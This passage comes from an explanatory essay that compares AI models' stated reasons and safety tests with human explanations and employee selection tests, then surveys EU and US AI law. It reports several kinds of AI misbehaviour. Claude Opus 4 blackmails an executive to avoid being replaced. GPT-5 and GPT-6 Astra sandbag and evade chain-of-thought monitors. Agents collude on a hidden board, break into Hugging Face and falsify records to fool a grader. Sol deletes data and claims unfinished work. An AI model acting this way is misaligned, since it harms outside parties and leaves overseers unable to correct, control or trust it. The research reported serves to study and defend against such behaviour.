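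*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) builds this comparison into its definition. A model counts as aware only if

P(reports a thought | planted) > P(reports a thought | not planted)

Of the 500 concepts the researchers tried, the model detected 242 at least 32% of the time and the rest less often, so its success depended a good deal on the concept.

Detecting a change is easier than identifying it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), a Qwen model and a Llama model often detected a planted concept but named the wrong one, and "apple" was an especially common wrong answer. Neither model gave a false alarm in the control trials, but there were only 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama. By the 3/n rule for trials with no false alarms, the true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%.

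A model's denial may be unreliable too. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted concepts in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. The model normally denied noticing anything, but its internal activity contained clear signs of detection, which faded in the last layers. When the researchers added a document to the prompt arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model's sensitivity rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. It also became better at identifying which of nine concepts had been planted, with the information in its answers rising from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. The model could therefore report something real, but whether it did depended on the prompt.

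One of the Claude experiments closely resembles choice blindness. The researchers put an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and asked whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually replied that the word was an accident. When the researchers also planted the concept of bread in its earlier activity, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and give a reason for it. The model was apparently checking the word against its earlier activity, which is a kind of self-knowledge, but the check was easy to fool and the model made up the reason.

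These experiments show that some models can sometimes report an artificial change in their activity. None of them asked a model to explain a decision, such as why it had refused a loan. To do that, the model would have to identify which of thousands of features mattered, and nobody has shown that a model can do so reliably.

### Why GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

Companies also have one model read another's chain of thought for signs of cheating or sabotage. *Monitorability* is how well such a monitor can identify what a model is doing. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated this lack of control as reassuring, because a model that cannot shape its written reasoning cannot easily hide anything there.

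Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which had much more control over its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, stated that Astra was harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had tested whether models could follow instructions about their own chains of thought. When the reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens (words or fragments of words), GPT-5.5 Thinking managed this 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it could sometimes commit sabotage undetected.

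Those results concern what Astra can do when someone tells it to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports tests without such instructions. A monitor read Astra's chain of thought and answered a question about its behaviour, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. OpenAI scored the monitor with a measure called g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two rates:

g-mean² = share of true cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared

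A monitor that catches 80% of true cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores zero, because it clears none of the innocent ones.

Scores based on the chain of thought were lower for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing at all. Most of the gap closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of the same length, except in two tests. In one of these, on health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of it, much as in the hint experiments. Astra's final answers in that test mentioned this influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so the explanation for the user was sometimes more informative than the private reasoning.

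Astra also depends less on its chain of thought. With written reasoning switched off, it could do far more than earlier models could. This weakens the reassurance from METR's experiment, since a chain of thought is most reliable on tasks that a model cannot do without it. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide essential reasoning in unrelated text, so complicated misconduct may still leave written traces. OpenAI also judged Astra better behaved overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, and thought this justified releasing it.

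Later evidence supports the same conclusion. On 10 November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that models better at predicting text can do more without written reasoning, and that further training can give models more control over what they write. The researchers called these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expected more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) a week later. As Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new Astra was better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, and more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz concludes that chain-of-thought monitoring has, or soon will have, little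 value where it matters most. OpenAI has not drawn so strong a conclusion, but it is looking for alternatives, including monitors that read a model's internal activity.

### What a stated reason is worth

Nobody has given people and models the same test, so we can't tell from these percentages which explain themselves better. Volunteers noticed 26% of the swapped faces and Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted being influenced by 25% of the hints, but noticing a swap is different from admitting an influence. People and models do both leave out real causes and give plausible reasons instead, and readers can't easily tell the false explanations from the true ones. Anyone who rejects a model's explanation only because it may be made up should be equally wary of the loan officer's explanation.

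But an officer's explanation is good evidence of what she considers a respectable reason, and fairly good evidence of the facts she deliberately weighed, while a model's explanation after the event may reveal little more than how people usually explain such decisions. A chain of thought can be better evidence than either, because it may be part of the process that produced the answer. People produce something similar only when asked to think aloud. Astra's results suggest that the chain of thought's advantage as evidence is shrinking.

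A model's reasons are also easier to check than a person's. If a model says that a professor's opinion made no difference to its answer, researchers can delete the opinion and run the question again a hundred times. If they have the model's weights, they can also look for the opinion's influence on its internal computation. Psychologists can detect that people have left out a cause mostly by comparing groups. Nisbett and Wilson used this method to show that position affected shoppers' choices overall, but it could not show that position affected any particular shopper.

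A person's stated reason can also be useful even if it is inaccurate, because of the pressure towards consistency that Peters describes. An officer who tells an applicant that two missed payments were too many will find it harder to approve a friend who has missed three. If a language model writes the same sentence, it may affect the model's decisions for the rest of that conversation. But the next applicant's conversation starts from the same weights, with no trace of the sentence unless the bank has stored it and supplies it again. The bank could also have a program compare each new decision with the reasons given for earlier ones and block any decision that conflicts with them. These measures would restore much of what the officer's memory and reputation provide, but the bank would have to build them, because asking the model for its reasons isn't enough.

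## Whether good behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use

A bank can test its loan officers and its models before relying on them, even if it can't fully trust the reasons they give. Employers have tested job applicants for more than a century, and psychologists have measured how accurately the results predict later work. That level of accuracy is a fair standard for AI tests, and it is lower than many people would guess.

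### What selection tests tell employers about people

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, reviewed decades of studies that measured the correlation between people's test results and their job performance, usually as rated by their supervisors. A correlation of 0 means that a test doesn't help predict performance, and 1 means that it ranks people perfectly. Structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers by fixed rules, had the highest average correlation, at 0.42.

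To see what that means, suppose an employer looks at everyone who scored in the top half on a test. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve and r is the correlation, the share of these people who also perform in the top half is:

share = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

| Selection method | Correlation | Top-half scorers who perform in the top half |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
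| Test of job knowledge | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 61% |
| Test of cognitive ability | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |
| Relevant experience before hiring | 0.07 | 52% |

Tossing a coin would give 50%. Even the best method is wrong about more than a third of the people it favours, and results vary between workplaces. For structured interviews, the mean correlation is 0.42 with a standard deviation of 0.19, so about one workplace in ten should expect a correlation below 0.18 (0.42 − 1.28 × 0.19).

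These figures are already adjusted for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings. For job knowledge, Sackett and colleagues divided the raw correlation of 0.31 by the square root of 0.60, their estimate of the ratings' reliability, to get 0.40. Earlier reviewers had made a second and often larger adjustment, because an employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed. If everyone it hired scored well, the test will seem to predict little among them, so reviewers raised the correlations to compensate. But many of the studies had tested existing employees, whom employers had mostly chosen by other methods, so those studies needed little adjustment. Without the second adjustment, the correlation for cognitive ability fell from 0.51 to 0.31. According to SIOP's *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, psychologists had confidently called cognitive ability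 the best predictor for over half a century.

Integrity tests, which try to identify dishonest or unreliable job applicants, are the nearest human equivalent to a test for hidden objectives. Two reviews of these tests, each covering about 7,000 people, found correlations with job performance of 0.44 and 0.18. Sackett and a colleague tried to explain why the two figures differed so much but could not. Neither figure shows how well the tests predict rare and serious betrayals like those of Aldrich Ames, which are harder to predict than ordinary performance.

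Imperfect prediction alone is therefore not a good reason to reject an AI test. Employers manage with weak tests because they supervise people after hiring them and can usually survive a bad choice. The four best predictors in the review were all specific to the job, so a bank would probably learn more from testing a model on a month of real loan files than from asking it general questions about honesty.

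Researchers don't yet have a comparable table for AI models. To make one, they would need test scores for many models and a record of how each one behaved in use. With 20 models, an observed correlation of 0.42 would have a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.73. The evidence so far comes from experiments and incidents.

### Models that recognise a test

People also behave differently when they know they are being tested. In 1988, Sackett and two colleagues found that supermarket cashiers' speed during a short test they knew about was only weakly related to their usual speed. But that test showed how fast the cashiers could work, whereas safety testers want to know how a model will behave when it detects no sign that anyone is checking.

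In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a joint study of training intended to stop models from acting covertly, for example by hiding relevant information from a user. The training reduced the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. The researchers also counted how often a model's chain of thought included remarks that it might be under test. During one training run, this rose from 2% to 20.6%. When they edited chains of thought to add or remove such remarks, models acted covertly less often with the remarks than without them. Some of the reduction in covert actions may therefore have come from better recognition of tests, but the researchers could not establish how much.

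An earlier Anthropic experiment, one of those Seth and Sankarapu rely on, suggests the effect can be large. Claude Opus 4 was working for a fictional company and had an opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. The model's own statements determined which runs fell into which group, so this was not a controlled comparison. It may sometimes have written that the situation was real because it was already likely to choose blackmail.

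By 2026, models' awareness of being tested had begun to stop testers from reaching conclusions. Apollo tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that January. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports, from the model's system card (the safety document that a developer publishes with a model), that Apollo said it could not properly assess the model's alignment (whether its aims match those its developers intended), partly because the model was strongly aware of being tested.

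Anthropic has also looked for this awareness in a model's internal activity, where it may exist without appearing in the text. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports it in about 29% of audit scenarios. When researchers suppressed the activity associated with tests and monitoring, the model cooperated more with misuse and harmful instructions. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little, and the model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without suppression. So recognising tests made Mythos Preview's results look somewhat too good, but did not account for most of its advantage over the older models.

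*Evaluation Awareness* treats the model's behaviour in the other 71% of scenarios as a more reliable signal. That is reasonable if the internal measure finds most cases where the model recognises a test, which is hard to check.

Thinking about a test is also different from cheating on it. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI uses *metagaming* for reasoning about how a task will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and *oversight gaming* for acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the result is supposed to measure. Most students metagame when they wonder what an examiner wants. Counting every mention of a test as a sign of deceit would therefore exaggerate the problem. Mentions are also an incomplete measure, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

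### Doing badly on purpose

Unlike a job applicant, a model may have a reason to look incapable, because its developer may retrain or restrict it if it turns out to be good at something dangerous. AI researchers call this deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*.

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, Apollo Research tested it for sandbagging (doing badly on purpose) and other kinds of deception. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 deceived less often than o3. It still gave auditors false measurements in some tests, used tools that it had promised not to use, and sandbagged to keep abilities that it would otherwise have lost. The goals in its instructions strongly affected how often it deceived. These results show that GPT-5 could sandbag when this served a goal it had been given, but they are weak evidence of how often it would do so for an ordinary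 user.

OpenAI's later finding that Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected has the same limit, because OpenAI had told it to try. The finding still means a low score on a test of dangerous skills shows only the minimum a model can do.

Psychologists face a similar problem with people who exaggerate memory loss to win compensation. They can show someone a list of pictures and then ask, for each of 100 pairs, which picture was on the list. A person who remembers nothing should get about 50 right by guessing. The chance of getting 35 or fewer is about 0.2%, so someone who scores that low has probably recognised the right answers and avoided them. The same check works on a model that always avoids the right answer, but it fails if the person or model deliberately scores about 50.

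Testers can train away a model's reluctance to show what it can do, which psychologists can't do with a claimant. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues taught models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good answers often restored the hidden ability without the password. But researchers had created that reluctance, and a model trying to hide its abilities might be harder to retrain.

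### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well two models could find and exploit security flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research prototype, not intended for release, that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other copies of itself. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities. Each running copy, or *agent*, was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment.

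Between 11 and 13 July, some of these agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They gained administrator access to part of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. About 1,200 agents had found one another on an unauthorised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Their written reasoning showed that they knew it was outside their task and unethical, but expected it to help the group. They were trying to fool the automated program they thought would score their work, and they hoped Hugging Face held clues about how that program worked. About 7% of the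 agents' records contained falsified entries, all apparently small-scale trials.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6% joined the message board. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. An evaluator who watched a few agents working alone would probably have seen nothing alarming, even though the same models behaved very differently once they had a hard task and other agents around them.

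Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that were allowed to work longer were also more likely to join the board.

### What earlier tests and warnings had shown

Pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol had already found several of these behaviours. Forkast, a trade news site, reported that the model often left its cheating out of the summaries it gave users, while calling it cheating in its chain of thought. In sabotage tests, it reasoned about the sabotage without disclosing it in 76% of the cases where it continued the sabotage. The UK's AI Security Institute saw signs that the model was anticipating how it might be monitored. OpenAI had recorded it deleting material from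 three virtual machines the user had not mentioned, and claiming to have finished work it had not done.

The tests had revealed a tendency to cheat, exceed instructions and conceal having done so. The reported results did not suggest that hundreds of agents would organise themselves and attack another company. The tests also covered only one of the two models, and the prototype did most of the damage.

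OpenAI had more direct warnings from its own systems:

- In May, agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another and got access to the internet. On 26 May, some used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. At around that time, an internal team noticed both the messages and forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that the test need not stop.
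- On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its security tests on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents reached the internet again.

OpenAI linked its agents to the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. This was as much a failure of supervision as of testing, because the evidence existed but the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

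OpenAI then used its latest methods to review millions of old records. It found that during one of the training runs behind the prototype, agents had increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch, and training had sometimes rewarded them for it. Unauthorised messages between agents had become more serious while staying about as common, so the change would not have shown up in a count of incidents.

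OpenAI is too generous in describing the attack as an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. It had deliberately trained the prototype to be persistent and to collaborate, and parts of the same pattern had appeared in May and June. OpenAI's other defence is stronger, although it relies on checks run after OpenAI knew what to look for. In preliminary experiments with the instructions and software that its customers use, the models' tendency to compromise outside systems fell to less than 1% of its previous level. A separate program that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

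The independent investigation has limits as well. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note. They could not run the prototype, and they relied on AI agents that were often unreliable to read most of the records. They were not asked to determine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a broader pattern. Their evidence about what the agents under investigation did is good, but we can't tell from it how often similar models would do such things elsewhere.

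### When tests tell models apart

After the attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that customers get, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. If these figures reflect a real difference, it is far larger than anything in Sackett's table.

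Astra also did better than Sol on a test closer to a work sample. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra showed about half as many signs of serious misconduct. To test whether Astra's resistance to manipulative prompts went beyond the examples in its training, OpenAI took the sound precaution of writing half the prompts with an attacking program whose output it had kept out of that training.

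*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the interpretation. It describes what is apparently the same test, in which OpenAI added a second "flag", the piece of data that proves success, to some of the hardest ExploitGym problems. An agent could get this flag only by leaving its assigned target. The post questions the result because Astra may have recognised the test, and argues that a misaligned model could pass many of OpenAI's published tests. The strength of a 0% score as evidence also depends on how many times OpenAI ran the test. By the 3/n rule, zero failures in 100 runs would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

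The two models ranked the other way round in a British test of supply-chain attacks, which involve tampering with software that other people will install. AISI ran a simulation, with OpenAI's security filters switched off, to see whether the models would carry out an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside the task. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that an early version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

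Both tests found a clear difference between the models, but a buyer who saw only one result would have wrongly predicted the other. This may be because AISI counted completed attacks, and Astra may have succeeded where Sol tried and failed, without being any more willing to attack. It may also be because AISI tested an early version. Or Astra may have learned to avoid situations that resemble the Hugging Face incident without learning a general rule about staying within its task. Each explanation would require a different fix, and the two percentages aren't enough to tell which is right.

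Six days after the release, OpenAI amended Astra's system card to say that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It also explained how the new test related to the model's training.

The best evidence that tests can work came on 28 September, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal safety tests. These results outweighed OpenAI's strong commercial reason to release the model.

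A bad result of this kind deserves more trust than a good one, because a model with a hidden objective has a reason to pass such a test, while no model has an obvious reason to fail it. Still, nobody will find out how GPT-6.1 Astra would have behaved with customers, just as an employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. If developers release only the models that pass, researchers will find it hard to measure how well the tests predict behaviour in use.

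### Whether looking inside improves the prediction

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The model had learned to exploit flaws in the programs that scored its answers, and to conceal this when asked about it. The teams knew something was wrong but not what. Three of the four identified the objective within three days.

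Supporters of interpretability often cite this exercise. Seth and Sankarapu write that teams with interpretability tools did much better than the team "denied data access", but that wording mixes up two differences between the teams. The successful teams had the model's weights, which they needed to examine its internal activity, and could also search its training data. The fourth team had neither and could only send the model prompts. The comparison therefore cannot show which kind of access mattered.

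The result is still evidence against relying on conversation alone. The uncertainty matters to regulators because searching training data takes far less specialised skill than interpreting features, so an inspector might get much of the benefit by demanding the data. Anthropic could test this by repeating the exercise with some teams given only the weights and others only the data.

Linear probes, the simple formulas applied to a model's internal activity, have produced more precise figures. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo trained probes on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, using simple examples of honest and dishonest answers. They then tested the probes on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on a safety test. Seth and Sankarapu give the results as AUROC scores between 0.96 and 0.999. AUROC is the chance that the probe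 scores a randomly chosen deceptive response higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would give 0.5.

Seth and Sankarapu cite a detection rate of 95–99%, measured at a cut-off where the probes wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations. This is much better than any selection test does with people, but the conditions were easier because the researchers knew which responses were deceptive and the model had not learned to mislead a probe. The 1% rate was measured on conversations unrelated to deception, so the probes might wrongly flag a higher share of honest replies in which a model discusses fraud or plays a liar in a story.

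Suppose a model gives a million responses a day and 100 of them are deceptive. A probe with these error rates would catch at least 95 of the deceptive responses, but it would also flag 1% of the honest ones, or about 10,000, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be right. A bank could not investigate every flag, but it could use the probe to choose which responses to check more slowly and carefully. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues thought that probes were promising for monitoring but not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

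Probes can also reveal something about a failure that the output does not show. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study of models that reason before answering. Probes found that the models' internal signal for refusing a harmful request was strong but dropped sharply partway through the reasoning. A behavioural test would record only that the model had complied. An engineer who knew that the refusal signal had dropped would have a much better idea of what to repair. But detecting the drop requires the model's weights, which the independent evaluators who test models for governments do not routinely get.

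## What existing laws demand of systems that nobody fully understands

Legislators could order developers to give independent evaluators that access. But some people doubt that laws on AI can work at all, because they argue that a system can't be regulated if nobody understands it.

### "You can't regulate what you don't understand"

People who say AI can't be regulated because nobody understands it may have several kinds of ignorance in mind, most of which have little to do with a model's weights. *We can't regulate if we don't know*, from the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that nobody yet knows what people will want AI for, so governments should keep to general rules, such as those against killing, poisoning and libel. City AM's *Ministers don’t understand artificial intelligence, so how can they regulate it?* argues that companies will innovate around the rules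 until officials understand AI. Both problems would remain even if researchers could explain every weight. The programmers of the first spreadsheet software understood every line of it, but they couldn't have listed everything accountants would do with it.

Pavlidis (2024) argues in *Unlocking the Black Box* that without clear explanations of how AI systems reach decisions, authorities "have no way to ensure compliance". He wants the law to require explanations, not leave AI unregulated. O'Reilly (2023), in *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand*, also favours regulation and says in his subtitle that it should begin with compulsory disclosure.

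Pavlidis's claim is too strong. On 2 December 2026, the EU began to apply a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban depends on what a system generates, so an inspector can prove a breach from the images without examining the model's weights.

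Ignorance makes bad rules more likely. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) describes how authorities in the early days of steam trains worried that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour, and overlooked the danger of exploding pressure vessels. But partial knowledge can be enough for a useful rule. In 1852 the US Congress required pressure tests for steamboat boilers, although engineers still disagreed about why boilers burst. The Regulatory Review article adds that waiting until people understand AI is also a decision, because AI will shape society in the meantime.

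### Dean Ball's case against duties of explanation

Dean Ball, an American policy writer, has a narrower and better argument, which is aimed at duties of explanation. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, called for AI systems to be explainable, and TIME pointed out how hard this would be when even experts struggled to understand them. A Senate policy document the following year suggested that opaque systems might be unacceptable where US law requires a clear understanding of how a system works. Ball replied in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. His argument runs roughly as follows:

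1. A neural network is an *emergent order*, which means that it results from human action but not from human design. Markets and brains are emergent orders too.
2. These systems develop through a long search for whatever works, and nothing in that search favours results that people can follow.
3. Some of them are *computationally irreducible*, a term from the scientist Stephen Wolfram. Even someone with perfect information can't predict exactly what they will do without working through the same steps.
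4. Forcing a network to be understandable would therefore make it less powerful.
5. So "regulations that expect perfect explainability from neural networks are unlikely to age well."

One of Wolfram's examples is a rule for colouring a row of squares black or white according to the row above. A child could learn the rule, but nobody knows how to find the colour of the middle square in the millionth row without working through the rows before it.

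Ball admired interpretability research, which had gone better than he expected, and thought engineers would make networks fairly predictable. His conclusion about perfect explanations is convincing, but narrower questions can still be answered. Someone who can't predict the millionth row can still change one square in the first row, run the rule again and see whether the result changes. A refused applicant asks this kind of question when she wants to know whether her missed payments made the difference.

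Ball's comparison with markets also gives little support for leaving AI unregulated. Nobody can fully explain a day's share prices, but governments still prosecute insider traders and make companies publish accounts. Ball later joined the advisory group for *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to put California's law on advanced AI into practice. He now works at OpenAI.

### What the laws require, and from when

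Some laws require developers to test their models and report on them. Others require an explanation for the person affected by a decision, or a human overseer who understands the system's output. The EU has postponed many of its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, which include credit scoring. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), these rules now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In the table, GDPR is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

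| Law or code | What it requires | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Test the most capable models, reduce their risks and report serious incidents | Binding since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Detailed steps for meeting Article 55 and related duties | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
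| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly similar duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Broadly similar duties | Enacted |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Explain automated decisions to people who ask | In force since 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Explain the part a high-risk system played in a decision | Depends on the high-risk rules, which start in December 2027 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Give reasons for refusing credit | In force |
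| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Design high-risk systems so that people can oversee and overrule them | Starts in December 2027, or August 2028 inside regulated products |

### Testing and reporting in Europe

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Developers have to evaluate these models with methods "reflecting the state of the art", and this includes trying to make them misbehave. They don't have to explain how the models work, but the standard rises as the science improves. If probes or circuit tracing became a normal part of safety testing, the Commission could argue that Article 55 already required them.

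The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. Developers don't have to sign it, but those who don't are expected to comply with its chapters in some other way, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The code covers risks including loss of control of a model, and it asks signatories to minimise the chance that a model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging. A company can document its precautions, but since OpenAI found that Astra could underperform undetected, it's hard to see how an outsider would confirm that they worked.

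Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Article 92 lets the Commission request access to a model for an evaluation through "appropriate technical means", including source code. This may cover the model's weights, though no court has decided whether it does.

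So the Commission can verify that a developer ran its tests and reported incidents on time, and it can repeat some of the tests. But for the reasons Seth and Sankarapu give, it can't verify that a model has no hidden objective. They judged that outsiders could check part of what Article 55 requires, and more if developers gave them secure access to the models.

### The first enforcement of Article 55

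The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests asked leading developers about safety, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and the other asked more than 30 companies about copyright and their training data.

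Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents at Anthropic the first test of these rules. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that some experts think the Act doesn't cover these incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official disagreed, telling reporters that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

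On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

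According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, which ones affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The same newsletter describes an open letter whose signatories complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They urged EU leaders to ensure full enforcement, including model evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

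A company can answer most of these questions from its logs, emails and security alerts. When OpenAI's staff saw agents using a message board in June, they needed someone to recognise its importance, which did not require interpreting the model's weights. The exception is the question about monitoring, which concerns how much of a model's reasoning anyone can read. So far, incomplete records, late reports and unclear legal scope have caused the Commission more visible trouble than opacity has. That could change if the Commission tries to establish why the agents behaved as they did.

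### California's approach and its imitators

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, as La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports. The larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several specified ways. La Nación's *Respaldada por Anthropic* adds that developers have 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and that a company can be fined for breaking its own framework.

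*Trust but Verify* explains that the law trusts companies to design their own precautions because they hold much of the expertise, and gives public bodies ways to check their claims. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy while AI is changing too fast for detailed rules. This approach suits an opaque technology, but a company can write a framework so vague that it is easy to follow.

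One part of SB 53 comes close to regulating a model's aims. A critical incident can include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. An investigator would have to infer deception from messages and actions, much as jurors infer an intention to kill. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack would qualify under this provision. The agents falsified records to fool a program that they thought would score their work, but OpenAI could dispute whether that made a catastrophe more likely. SB 53's separate provision on loss of control would not cover the attack, because it requires death or bodily injury and nobody was injured.

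AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the California, New York and Illinois laws share three elements: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's law is untested because it hasn't taken effect. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes two further California laws, one that sets up a framework for independent audits and another that creates a register of auditors. How useful the audits are will depend on whether auditors can examine models and training data or only read documents.

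These state laws may not last. The Regulatory Review notes that President Trump has issued an executive order aimed at overriding state rules on AI. In September, leading AI executives met him in Washington to endorse what Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* calls a federal vision that favours self-regulation. Commitments made under self-regulation are voluntary, so a regulator could not fine a company for breaking them.

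### A refused loan in Vienna

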